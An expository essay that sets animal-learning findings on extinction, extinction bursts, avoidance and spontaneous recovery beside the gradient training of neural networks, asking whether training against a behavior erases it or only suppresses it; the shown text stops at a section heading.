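# Extinction, spontaneous recovery and partial reinforcement, and what they suggest about trained AI systems

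## Conditioning, reinforcement and gradient training: the basic terms

A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more and more often. If the food stops, the rat keeps pressing for a while, but less with each session. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and several treatments for unwanted fears and habits are based on it. A typical experiment takes less than two weeks. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) kept 32 rats at 80 percent of their starting weight and gave them half an hour a day with a lever that delivered small food pellets. Over five days, the rats pressed faster and faster. For the next four days, the lever delivered no pellets, and the rats pressed less and less.

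Three findings recur in this research. When a response stops being rewarded, animals usually give it up gradually. After a delay, they often make the response again without any reward in the meantime, which is called spontaneous recovery. Animals that were rewarded only some of the time often persist longer after the rewards stop than animals that were rewarded every time.

AI developers face a loosely similar situation. They train a neural network to behave in one way, later stop rewarding that behavior or train against it, and want to know whether the network has lost the behavior or only stopped showing it. Whether they can learn anything from the animal findings depends on how similar the two kinds of training are, and judging that requires knowing the basic terms of both.

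### Two kinds of conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns to associate a signal with an outcome. Ivan Pavlov rang a bell and then fed a dog, and after several pairings the dog salivated at the bell. The bell had become a conditioned stimulus, a signal that produces a response because the experimenter has paired it with something that matters to the animal. The outcome can also be unpleasant. According to Noba's textbook module *Conditioning and Learning*, a rat that hears a tone just before a mild foot shock fears the tone after one or two pairings.

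Pairing a signal with an outcome is not always enough to produce learning. Suppose a dog already knows that a bell means food, and the experimenter starts switching on a light together with the bell before the food arrives. The dog learns nothing about the light, because the bell already predicts the food. Psychologists call this blocking, and they infer from it that learning depends on prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome the animal expected. The Rescorla-Wagner rule of 1972 expresses this idea as an equation.

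In operant conditioning, an animal learns to associate its own response with an outcome, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet. The pellet is a reinforcer, meaning food, shock or another outcome whose delivery establishes and maintains a learned response. The food Pavlov gave his dogs was a reinforcer too. In practice, operant and Pavlovian learning occur together, since a rat that earns food in a particular chamber can also learn to associate the chamber with food.

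Pavlovian and operant experiments differ in a way that matters a good deal for extinction. A Pavlovian experimenter decides how often the animal meets the signal without the outcome, while a rat in an operant experiment controls its own exposure to unrewarded presses. Once the rat stops pressing, it no longer finds out whether the lever works.

### Schedules of reinforcement

Under continuous reinforcement, the reinforcer follows every response or every presentation of the signal. Under partial reinforcement, it follows only some of them. In Pavlovian work, partial reinforcement usually means reinforcing a percentage of trials. In operant work, the schedule can depend on the number of responses or on elapsed time, and the requirement can be fixed or vary around an average, which gives four basic schedules. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to develop operant methods, described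 them in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957).

| Schedule | Which response brings the reinforcer | Typical responding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every *n*th response, for example every 210th | High rate, with a pause after each reinforcer |
| Variable ratio | The response that completes a count varying around an average, as in gambling machines | Very high rate |
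| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time, for example ten minutes | Slow start, then acceleration until the reinforcer comes |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time varying around an average, for example three minutes | Steady rate |

The 32 rats worked on a variable-interval schedule that averaged 30 seconds. Skinner thought the patterns differed because each schedule happens to reinforce a different way of responding. On an interval schedule, the chance of food grows during a pause, so the first response after a pause is especially likely to produce food. Ratio schedules tend to reinforce responses that come in quick runs.

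Animals trained on a lean ratio schedule, which requires many responses per reinforcer, can keep responding many times after reinforcement stops. One of Skinner's pigeons, which had worked for a long time at 900 pecks per reinforcer, made 73,000 pecks in the first four and a half hours after the food stopped. We can't tell from one bird how much of this pecking came from the rarity of the food and how much from long training or a habit of pecking very fast.

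### Extinction, and what it is not

"Extinction" refers to both a procedure and its result. Aubrey Daniels' *Extinction 101*, a primer on a consultancy's website, warns that people often use both meanings together. The procedure is to present the signal, or allow the response, without the reinforcer. The result is the decline in responding that follows. A rat may still press the lever briskly on the second day of the procedure. By the fortieth day it may not press at all, so the procedure is formally in force but there are no responses left to extinguish. The result can also be limited to one person or setting. For example, a child whose father never gives in to whining, but whose mother usually does, stops whining only at the father.

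Some definitions of extinction include a theory of how it works. The glossary of *The amygdala*, a review of that brain region's role in reward and fear, defines extinction as the formation of a new inhibitory memory rather than unlearning. That may well be right, but it builds into the definition a claim that researchers are still testing. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* accepts new learning as the majority view but adds that recent data point to erasure in some cases. Defining extinction by the procedure and the decline in responding leaves open whether the original learning is erased.

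Forgetting is the loss of a response through disuse, without any unreinforced trials, and it can be very slow. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) described pigeons that had learned to peck a particular spot on a lighted pattern and had then lived as ordinary breeding birds. Four of them saw the pattern again after four years, and all four pecked quickly and extensively. The best struck the right spot within two seconds and made about 700 pecks in the next hour. Skinner estimated that this was a quarter to a half of what the bird would have done without the delay, so the response had weakened. *Verbal Behavior* (2025), the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition of Skinner's book on language, states that "an extinguished response is not forgotten"; the animal does not make the response in the circumstances where extinction took place. Disuse alone would weaken a response over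 time, so the return of an extinguished response after a delay needs explaining.

Punishment leaves the reinforcer in place and adds an unpleasant consequence. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats could still press a lever for alcohol or cocaine, but some presses also brought a foot shock. The rats pressed less. Other rats received the same number of shocks at the same times regardless of what they did, and these shocks had no effect on pressing for food or cocaine. The punished rats had therefore learned that pressing led to shock, whereas a rat in extinction learns that pressing leads to nothing. Removing something pleasant can also be punishment. WSU's *Module 6*, a course text, gives the example of a professor who deducts points for lateness. This differs from extinction because the student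 loses points already earned, rather than failing to earn new ones.

A trainer can also reinforce a replacement behavior. In *Extinction 102*, Lattal recommends combining this with extinction to eliminate problem behavior. For example, a teacher might stop responding to a child's shouting and respond promptly when the child raises a hand. The shouting then declines both because it no longer gets attention and because raising a hand does. This makes the decline weaker evidence about extinction itself than a decline in lever pressing in a bare chamber with one lever.

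### How researchers measure a response

Researchers usually measure operant behavior by its rate, the number of responses per minute. Skinner argued that rate was the only measure that rose smoothly as a single animal learned and fell smoothly in extinction, and that it came closest to measuring the probability of a response, the quantity of interest in a science of behavior. In experiments with separate trials, researchers can estimate this probability directly as the share of trials on which the animal responds.

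Latency is the time an animal takes to respond. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* (Goodman and Packard, 2019) reviews experiments that measure extinction by how long a rat takes to run down an alley to a food well that is now empty. Skinner distrusted this measure. In one study, pigeons pecked about a third of a second after a signal. This remained the most common delay during extinction, though some pecks now came earlier or later. Averaging many readings would have made the delay appear to lengthen gradually, although it did not do so in any individual bird.

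Researchers measure fear differently. In rodents, the most common measure is freezing, the fraction of the signal during which the animal makes no movement except to breathe. According to *Assessing Fear Following Retrieval + Extinction Through Suppression of Baseline Reward Seeking*, most researchers used conditioned suppression for several decades before freezing became the more common measure. They trained a rat to press a lever for food, sounded a tone that the rat had learned to fear, and recorded how much the pressing dropped.

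Low freezing scores are hard to interpret. Researchers generally read them as a sign of poor learning or, after extinction, of successful extinction. *Sexually divergent expression of active and passive conditioned fear responses in rats* argues that an animal may express fear by trying to escape, so the lower freezing that many studies report in females could reflect a different strategy rather than a learning deficit. *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting*, a later study of mice that added control conditions, largely supported freezing as the measure. It found that running and darting came mainly from processes other than learned association, and that freezing was the purest reflection of learned association. This supports treating freezing as a sign of learned fear when it occurs, but the absence of freezing doesn't prove that the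 animal has learned nothing.

### Learning and performance

The dispute over freezing is one instance of a general difficulty, which is that researchers have to infer learning from performance. Performance is the behavior an observer can record, and learning is the lasting change that makes the behavior possible. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review mostly about instruction and training, says that performance during training is often an unreliable index of learning.

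A rat can stop responding without losing what it learned. In one experiment that Noba describes, rats learned that one lever gave sugar water and another gave pellets, and then fell ill after drinking sugar water away from the levers. Back in the chamber, when neither lever gave anything, they avoided the sugar lever. They remembered that it gave sugar water, which they no longer wanted. (After months of practice, rats go on pressing anyway, out of habit.) A rat can also learn without responding. Experimenters have placed rats directly in the end of an alley where they used to find food, now empty, and kept them there. These rats made no runs during the confinement, but Goodman and Packard report that when they started again from the far end, they ran more slowly than rats confined in a neutral box.

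During training, an animal's performance can understate what it has learned. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, mice had to lick a tube after one tone and hold back after another. Early in training they licked on 96 percent of the correct tones and 81 percent of the wrong ones, which suggested they could barely tell the tones apart. When the experimenters took the tube away for a few trials, the same mice licked on 93 percent of the correct tones and only 19 percent of the wrong ones. A follow-up with people, *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, found a similar improvement but attributed it to a weaker general urge to act, not to the unmasking of hidden knowledge. The two papers disagree about why the reward interfered, but on either explanation the mice could tell the tones apart better than their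 scores on rewarded trials indicated.

Skinner rejected the distinction between learning and the behavior that shows it. He called the idea that the real learning happens somewhere behind the behavior "the use of theory as a refuge from the data." In his view, one operation raises the rate of responding, another lowers it, and nothing in the behavior corresponds to a hidden force holding it down. His warning has some merit, since anyone can claim that a vanished response survives underneath, but that claim can be tested. If the response comes back after a delay or in another room, or if the animal relearns it unusually fast, some of the original learning must have lasted. Suppression stops a behavior from appearing, while erasure removes the learning that supports it, and the two look identical as long as the conditions stay the same.

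### Gradient training

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To train it, a program computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.20 gives a loss of about 1.61 and a probability of 0.25 a loss of about 1.39. The program then works out how the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

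new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient is the set of these slopes for all the weights. Gradient training repeats this step over many examples.

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as questions paired with good answers, using the same kind of loss. Each step makes the demonstrated answer more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, the combined probability of the other answers falls, even though none of them appears in the data. In that respect, fine-tuning is more like reinforcing a competing response than like extinction.

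Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model produces answers by sampling from its own probabilities, and a person, another model or an automatic check gives each answer a reward. In a common version the program subtracts a baseline, often the average reward for several answers to the same question, and adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference:

change in weights ∝ (r − b) × gradient of log p(answer)

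Suppose the model samples four answers. One is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The update makes the correct answer more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all four answers earn 0, none differs from the average and the rewards change nothing. When a behavior is no longer rewarded, training can therefore either make it less likely or leave it alone, depending on what else the model sampled. An answer that the model never samples gets no direct update, much as a rat that never presses a lever learns nothing new from it.

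A disposition is a trained system's tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Testers estimate it as animal researchers do, from how often the behavior appears under the conditions they try. They can inspect a network's weights in a way they can't inspect a rat's memory, but the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. A low rate of some behavior in a network, as in an animal, is therefore primarily a fact about performance.

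## Extinction: how a response declines when reward stops

When rewards stop, responding usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, compares this pattern to the learning curve, in which the biggest changes also come in the early sessions. Psychologists call a response resistant to extinction if it takes a long time to decline.

Results from individual experiments are less clear-cut. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, rats pressed a lever for two especially tasty pellets and a light. After six sessions without either, they pressed far less. They also pressed less on a second lever that had never done anything, so part of the drop may have been a general loss of interest in the chamber. A Pavlovian response took longer to decline in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in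 Negative Prediction Error Learning*, where the experimenters stopped reinforcing some cues and kept reinforcing others. Mice first responded reliably less to the unreinforced cues in the fifth session, but did so consistently only in the last six of the 14 sessions.

While the old response declines, animals try other things. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* reports how rats spread their presses over several levers. In the first session of extinction, they pressed the additional levers more, but for most rats the order of the levers from most to least pressed stayed much the same. By the end of extinction, most rats' order was little like the original. Therapists can use this variability. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, cite work with young boys whose hitting was extinguished during social encounters. The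 boys began to show new behavior, such as playing with toys, which adults could then reinforce.

Animals also become agitated. Skinner noticed that a pigeon whose pecks no longer brought food would coo, move rapidly about the cage and flap its wings. He thought this emotional behavior interfered with pecking and might be enough to explain why the rate dropped early in extinction. Other psychologists have used this frustration to explain why the rate sometimes goes up.

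### The extinction burst

An extinction burst is a temporary increase in responding at the start of extinction. The animal may respond more often, harder or for longer. Bursts particularly worry clinicians, because a child who hits himself to get attention could hurt himself badly if the hitting increases when the attention stops.

Extinction bursts are less common than clinicians once assumed. In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Lerman and Iwata examined 113 sets of data from applied research and found a burst in 24 percent of them. Bursts seemed less likely when therapists combined extinction with other procedures. In *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts* (2024), Muething, Cariveau and colleagues found the same rate in 108 clinical cases.

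Laboratory estimates vary much more, partly because of differences in how much the subject wants the reinforcer at the time. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated but not clinically actionable* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 69 adults with disabilities. Nearly all of them earned a snack or half a minute of a favorite sound by picking up a die and putting it down. Just before extinction, the experimenters gave some participants a single reinforcer and gave others almost as many as they wanted. Bursts appeared in 19 of the 33 people who had received only one and 7 of the 36 who had received plenty. The number of responses required for each reinforcer made almost no difference to how many people showed a burst.

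The figures also depend on what counts as a burst. Some researchers look only at the first minute of extinction, and a brief rise there can disappear in the average for a whole session. Others measure force instead of rate. *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion during training* compared how hard people pressed a button in the last minute of reinforcement and the first minute of extinction. Some participants had already been pressing unusually hard at the start of each new session, while reinforcers were still coming, so a hard press from them at the start of extinction may have had nothing to do with losing the reinforcer.

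The traditional explanation of the burst is that losing an expected reward is frustrating, and frustration makes the animal do whatever it is doing more vigorously. Some evidence fits this explanation. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, bursts are most common after continuous reinforcement and at high reinforcement rates, when the animal has good reason to expect food. They also describe mice whose dopamine neurons were genetically altered to respond strongly to earned rewards. These mice learned quickly and showed a large burst, while mice with less responsive neurons showed almost none. But if frustration can either speed up a response or interfere with it, as Skinner thought, it can explain nearly any result after the fact unless the theory also predicts which effect will occur.

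In 2022, the psychologist Timothy Shahan proposed a theory that explains the burst without frustration. It relies on the time that eating takes. Suppose a rat spends half of each session fetching and eating pellets, and presses the lever 40 times a minute during the other half. Its average over the session is 20 presses a minute. When the pellets stop, the rat can press for the whole session. If it does, its average doubles to 40, even though it is pressing no faster than before. The increase doesn't last, because the value of pressing falls as the rat keeps getting nothing for it.

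This explains several facts. Bursts should be more common after schedules that require few responses per reinforcer, because the animal spends much of those sessions eating. They should also be short, and disappear when another source of reinforcement is available to fill the free time. Whether a burst appears can also depend on whether researchers subtracted eating time when they calculated the earlier rate, which they don't always report. In the example above, subtracting it would eliminate the burst. *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* reports a rise in pressing during the first session without the drug, followed by a decline over seven sessions. The loss of the drug may have freed the mice to press more, although the drug could also have slowed them down directly.

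But free time can't explain why an animal would press harder. European badgers that fail to find food quickly switch from digging with one foreleg to digging faster with both, which looks more like extra effort than spare time. Shahan presented his theory as preliminary, and Lambert and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that researchers still knew little about why bursts occur. Bursts also seem to recur in later extinctions if they bring the reinforcers back, and to become smaller with repetition if they don't. A parent who gives in at the height of a tantrum may therefore be teaching the child to have bigger tantrums.

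### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The best-known mathematical account of the decline is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner wrote for Pavlovian conditioning. It gives the amount an animal learns on each trial:

change in V = ab(L − V)

V is the strength of the association between the signal and the outcome, or roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome after the signal. L is the value V would eventually reach if the outcome always followed the signal. (Psychologists usually write it as λ, and it is unrelated to the loss in gradient training.) L is larger for bigger outcomes and 0 when no outcome occurs. The letter a stands for how noticeable the signal is, and b for how readily the outcome produces learning. Both lie between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

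Suppose ab is 0.2 and L is 1 when food comes. The signal doesn't predict food at first, so V starts at 0. On the first rewarded trial the error is 1, and V rises by 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16, to 0.36. After ten rewarded trials, V is about 0.89. If the food then stops, L drops to 0, and the error on the next trial is −0.89. V falls by a fifth of its current value on that trial and on every trial after it.

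| Trials completed | V while food follows the signal | V after food stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

So the rule produces the right general shape, a steep fall that flattens out. It doesn't produce a burst, because V starts to fall on the first trial without food. The example assumes that b stays the same when the food stops. Rescorla and Wagner allowed b to be smaller on unrewarded trials, which would make extinction slower than learning.

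Some evidence from the brain suggests that animals compute an error of this kind. Anselme and Güntürkün summarize recordings from dopamine neurons, which briefly become more active when a reward arrives unexpectedly and less active when an expected reward fails to arrive. Their activity barely changes when the reward matches what the animal expected. L − V is likewise positive, negative and zero in these three cases. However, we can't tell from the recordings how the brain uses the error, including whether a negative error weakens the old association or leads the animal to learn something new.

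Engineers had already found the same rule for a different purpose. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described a way of adjusting the weights of a simple electronic circuit so that its output would approach a target. Their method is often called the delta rule, and in 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that it is essentially the Rescorla-Wagner rule. To see why, let each possible signal i have its own weight wᵢ, and let xᵢ be 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is absent. The animal's total expectation is the sum of the weights of the signals that are present:

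V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Now define the squared prediction error as E = ½(L − V)². The slope of E with respect to one weight is −(L − V)xᵢ. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step η against the slope:

change in wᵢ = η(L − V)xᵢ

When a signal is present, xᵢ is 1, and with η equal to ab this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The weight of an absent signal doesn't change. The rule is therefore gradient descent on squared prediction error in a linear system, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, except that a can differ between signals, so some weights may change in bigger steps than others. The sum also explains blocking, since the bell's weight leaves no prediction error to increase the light's weight.

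For a single signal, the rule treats extinction as unlearning. Rewarded trials raise V, and unrewarded trials lower it. Once V has fallen to 0.10, the equation treats an animal that learned the signal well and then lost it the same as one that barely learned it. V can't rise again by itself under the rule, so the rule can't explain why an extinguished response often returns after a delay. Other kinds of evidence also suggest that much of the original learning survives.

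Clark Hull, an American psychologist of the generation before Rescorla and Wagner, had explained the decline without assuming that the animal unlearns anything. In his theory, as *Resistance to Extinction* describes it, every response leaves behind something like fatigue, which makes the next response a little less likely and fades with rest. During training, each reward strengthens the habit by more than the fatigue holds it back. Once the rewards stop, the habit gets no stronger but the fatigue keeps building up, and eventually the animal pauses. Resting is a relief, and the relief reinforces not responding. Over many pauses, the animal acquires a permanent tendency to hold back, while the habit keeps its full strength.

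Hull's account is therefore one of suppression and Rescorla and Wagner's one of erasure, and the curve alone can't tell us which is right.

### What makes extinction faster or slower

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts how quickly a response will stop. Suppose an animal stops responding when V falls below 0.1. With the numbers above, an animal that had ten rewarded trials stops after ten unrewarded ones. If it had a hundred rewarded trials, V starts at almost exactly 1, and the animal stops after eleven unrewarded ones. If the reward was also twice as large, so that L was 2, it stops after fourteen. The rule therefore predicts that more training and larger rewards both make a response last longer, as common sense would suggest.

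In experiments, larger rewards and longer training often make a response die out sooner once reward stops. *Resistance to Extinction* cites work by Roberts and by Amsel in which animals trained with larger rewards gave up faster, and notes that a number of studies found the same after more rewarded trials. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, observed that training an animal well past the point of learning often lowers its resistance to extinction. These results come from continuous reinforcement, and responses usually last longer after partial reinforcement.

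One explanation is that a long run of large rewards makes their absence easy to notice, as when a rat has found a big meal at the end of the alley a hundred times in a row and then finds none. On this view, which goes back to Mowrer and Jones, extinction depends partly on telling the new situation from the old one. Another explanation is that the rat is more frustrated when it expected more, and the frustration drives it away from the empty food cup. Either could be true, but neither fits the simple rule, in which a larger reward only means that V has further to fall. The frustration explanation also has the same problem as before, because frustration has to end a response here that it is supposed to invigorate during the burst.

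The size of a reward is also different from how much an individual values it. Lambert and colleagues measured value by requiring more and more responses per reinforcer and recording the highest requirement each person met before stopping. Among 90 adults, this measure was significantly correlated with several measures of persistence once the reinforcers ended. The relation was hard to see in the individual data, however, and the researchers concluded that clinicians couldn't yet use it to plan treatment. In the earlier experiment with 69 of the same people, those who had received only one reinforcer just before extinction were more likely to persist than those who had received plenty, especially if each reinforcer had required many responses. Comparing how fast two groups give up therefore requires knowing how much each group still wanted the reinforcer.

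Anselme and Güntürkün report that a response declines faster when another source of reward is available. The animal can then abandon the old response before making many unrewarded attempts.

### Why avoidance responses last

Responses that prevent something unpleasant can be very persistent. Solomon describes a typical procedure in which a gate opens at one end of an alley, and a rat has five seconds to run to a safe box at the other end before the floor delivers a shock. After a few shocks, the rat usually runs in time. If the experimenter then disconnects the shock, the rat may keep running.

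In the best-known demonstrations, from the early 1950s, Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier at a signal that came shortly before a very strong shock. Many of the dogs kept jumping after the experimenters switched the shock off for good, some for hundreds of trials. By comparison, *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior* (Wyrwicka, 1980) reports that a dog trained with a signal and an unavoidable shock to the leg stops flexing the leg at the signal within a few sessions once the shocks end. Avoidance is also much easier to extinguish when the shock is weak or comes long after the signal.

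Part of the explanation is that a dog that jumps every time never stays long enough to find out that the shock has stopped. To the dog, a trial on which it avoided a shock is the same as a trial on which there was no shock to avoid. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability for PTSD* makes this point about the Wistar-Kyoto rat, a strain that avoids almost perfectly. A rat that presses a lever for food, by contrast, gets evidence that the food has stopped each time a press brings nothing.

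The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same result if we treat the jump as a signal of safety. Suppose the buzzer has a weight of 1 for shock and jumping has a weight of −1. When the dog jumps, its total expectation of shock is 0. No shock comes, so the error is also 0 and neither weight changes. The dog's fear of the buzzer would therefore stay as strong however many times it heard the buzzer and jumped. Here, unlike in ordinary extinction, the missing shock causes no unlearning because the jump already accounts for it.

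If this is right, forcing the animal to stay should extinguish the response, but it doesn't always do so. When Solomon and his colleagues put up a glass barrier, the dogs stopped trying to jump, but they jumped again when the glass was gone. They may have learned only that the buzzer was safe when there was glass in the way. In another experiment that Wyrwicka reviews, a few minutes' confinement on the grid where the shocks had occurred led to rapid extinction, though a later researcher found that this didn't always work.

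The jump also has an immediate benefit because it usually turns off the frightening signal. Elżbieta Fonberg removed this benefit by leaving the signal on after the dog responded, until the dog had gone ten seconds without responding again. Avoidance then extinguished completely in four sessions, or 46 trials. Wyrwicka concludes that relief from the signal had been rewarding the response all along, so dogs in an ordinary extinction procedure were still being reinforced. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation fits the result just as well, which is that leaving the signal on gave the dogs much more experience of the signal without the shock.

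Psychologists disagree about whether the dogs were still afraid. *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories, cites their persistence as evidence against the idea that fear drives avoidance, since repeatedly sounding a buzzer without shock ordinarily reduces fear. Solomon and Wynne thought instead that a dog that jumps quickly escapes before its fear develops, which protects the fear from extinction. Heart-rate measurements from another study offer some support for the idea that fear remains. The heart sped up at a sound that had once come before shock, returned to normal as soon as the animal responded and the sound stopped, and sped up again when the sound next came on. Brief exposures that end in a jump are also a poor test of what happens when an animal has to listen to the whole signal.

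Learning to avoid a shock doesn't necessarily make fear of its signal harder to extinguish. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports three experiments in which rats that had learned to avoid shock by stepping onto a platform lost their fear of the signal about as well as yoked comparison rats. In two of these experiments the platform was available throughout extinction, so having a way to avoid doesn't always preserve fear. The amount of training does seem to matter. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats after 8 and 20 days of avoidance training. With a plastic barrier blocking the platform, both groups froze equally at first, but after four days of tones without shock, the rats with 20 days of training froze more. Extra training made this fear last longer, although it often makes a food-rewarded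 response extinguish faster.

Punishing an avoidance response can increase it. A rat that learned to run because of shocks tends at first to run more when it is shocked for running. Solomon describes an experiment by Carlsmith in which some rats had learned to run from a shock and others from a loud horn. The rats stopped running sooner when they were punished with the one they hadn't been trained with. A familiar punishment may remind the rat why it was running.

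Even after a rat learns that the shock has stopped, it may start avoiding again. The Wistar-Kyoto rats reduced their avoidance during an extinction session, and housing them in pairs to make them less anxious sped this up. But on the first trial of the next session, they avoided again.

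## Spontaneous recovery: why the response returns after a delay

The Wistar-Kyoto rats started avoiding the shock again, although nothing between the two sessions had taught them that it was back. Ivan Pavlov had seen extinguished responses return in this way decades earlier, and he took this as proof that extinction leaves the original learning in place.

### Pavlov's dogs

In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), Pavlov describes a lecture demonstration with a dog that had learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. He ran the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without feeding the dog. By the last presentation, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced only three drops. Pavlov continued his lecture and started the metronome again 23 minutes later. This time the dog started salivating after five seconds and produced six drops.

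That experiment used a single dog, whose response had not quite disappeared. In another, a dog saw meat powder out of its reach every three minutes. Macmillan's *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation*, a textbook figure based on Pavlov's data, shows that the dog no longer salivated at the fifth and sixth presentations. Two hours later, the response had partly returned.

Pavlov believed that every well-established response returns to full strength, after anything from a few minutes to many hours. The delay depended mostly on how deep the extinction had gone. If he kept presenting the signal after the dog had stopped salivating, the dog's behavior didn't change, but the response took longer to come back. So when two dogs have both stopped salivating to a metronome, the response may be more deeply extinguished in one than in the other, and one way to tell is to measure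 how long it takes to return in each.

Pavlov concluded that extinction builds up an active process of inhibition, which holds the response down and later fades. He rejected two other explanations for the decline. If extinction destroyed the connection between the signal and the response, the response could not return without new training, but it did return. If the salivary glands were tired, making them work harder should delay the recovery, but giving the dog food or acid, which made the glands secrete more, brought the response back sooner.

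A dispute in Pavlov's laboratory gave him more evidence. The response to meat powder normally took half an hour to an hour to recover. Some of his colleagues found that putting a little weak acid in the dog's mouth restored it within minutes, while others found no such effect. One of them, Zavadsky, showed that both groups were right. The response to meat powder was largely back when he tested a dog 40 seconds after it had stopped salivating to the acid, but had almost gone again when he waited seven minutes. Touching the dog or entering the room had a similar short-lived effect. Pavlov interpreted this to mean that a distraction briefly disrupts inhibition, which is more fragile than the excitation underneath.

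This is strong evidence that extinction doesn't erase all of the original learning. It is weaker evidence that extinction erases none of it, because a dog could salivate normally again even after losing some of that learning.

### Recovery over days and weeks

Fear takes longer to return than salivation did in Pavlov's dogs. In 2002, Gregory Quirk published an experiment in which rats learned to fear a tone paired with shock, then heard it without shock until they stopped freezing. Different groups heard the tone again after 0 to 14 days in their home cages. The rats froze more the longer they had waited, which is why *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) uses the experiment as its main example of recovery. Lebron (2004), from Quirk's laboratory, adds that freezing stays low for several days and eventually returns to its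 original level.

Quirk also concluded that the rats' memory of extinction outlasted the recovery of their fear. If so, a response can return without the animal forgetting the extinction trials. The animal may remember both the shocks and their absence, and act on its memory of the shocks again.

*Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* extends the delay to four weeks. Rats that had received shocks in a chamber spent 30 minutes there without any. The experimenters tested them the next day and again 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later, with six to nine rats in each group. Extinction reduced their fear at first but not permanently. The first test also exposed the rats to the chamber without shock, so it may have slowed the recovery a little.

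The data on people are less orderly. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 articles, most of which describe a test about 24 hours after extinction. That delay may produce the strongest recovery, and some studies found less fear after several weeks than after a day. The review did not pool the results statistically because the experiments differed too much. Many researchers report an index that compares a person's response at the test with their response during an earlier phase, but they calculate it in several ways, which makes it easier to arrive at a result that others can't replicate.

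The extent of recovery also varies. Pavlov and Quirk both reported full recovery, but in most experiments the response returns only in part. Recovery also shrinks with repeated extinction. Anselme and Güntürkün cite work in which each recovery in rats was smaller than the one before, though some recovery remained after more than a hundred rounds. Extinction also gets faster with repetition. Pavlov's dogs needed fewer unfed presentations each time, and some eventually stopped salivating after just one.

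### Why the delay is hard to isolate

The simplest way to measure recovery is to compare an animal's last response in extinction with its first response in the next session. But the animal may be hungrier or more alert on the second day, and it has just come out of its home cage. Any of these differences could increase responding even if the delay had no effect on memory.

Testing separate groups at different delays, as Quirk did, avoids some of these problems but leaves another. Three intervals are involved, and they are tied together:

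time from training to test = time from training to extinction + time from extinction to test

Lengthening the interval between extinction and testing also changes either the interval between conditioning and extinction or the one between conditioning and testing. In Quirk's experiment, the rats that waited two weeks after extinction had also waited longer since the original shocks. If fear of a tone grows or fades over two weeks for reasons unrelated to extinction, that change will look like part of the recovery. Rats that learned to fear the tone and waited equally long without going through extinction would show how large this change is.

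In another design, Rescorla trained animals with two signals at the same time and tested both at the same time, but extinguished one early and the other just before the test, so only the response to the first had time to recover. Hunger, age and time since training were the same for both signals at the test. However, the first signal was also extinguished sooner after training, and in 2004 Rescorla found that this timing also affects recovery.

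In the first of Rescorla's four experiments, 16 rats learned over eight days that one signal, a noise or a light, meant food, and over the next eight days that the other one did. The following day, both signals occurred without food. The rats had responded equally to the two signals at the end of training, entering the food tray about 12 times per minute, and they responded equally throughout extinction. When tested two days later, and again five days after that, they responded more to the signal they had learned second. Rescorla found a similar difference with rats that pressed a lever and pulled a chain, and with pigeons that pecked at colored bars.

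A response recovers more if extinction follows soon after training. Rescorla's preferred design can therefore exaggerate recovery, because the signal extinguished early had a shorter gap between training and extinction. He recommended using several designs, since a different factor varies along with the delay in each. He also thought recovery probably has more than one cause.

### Inhibition that fades faster than excitation

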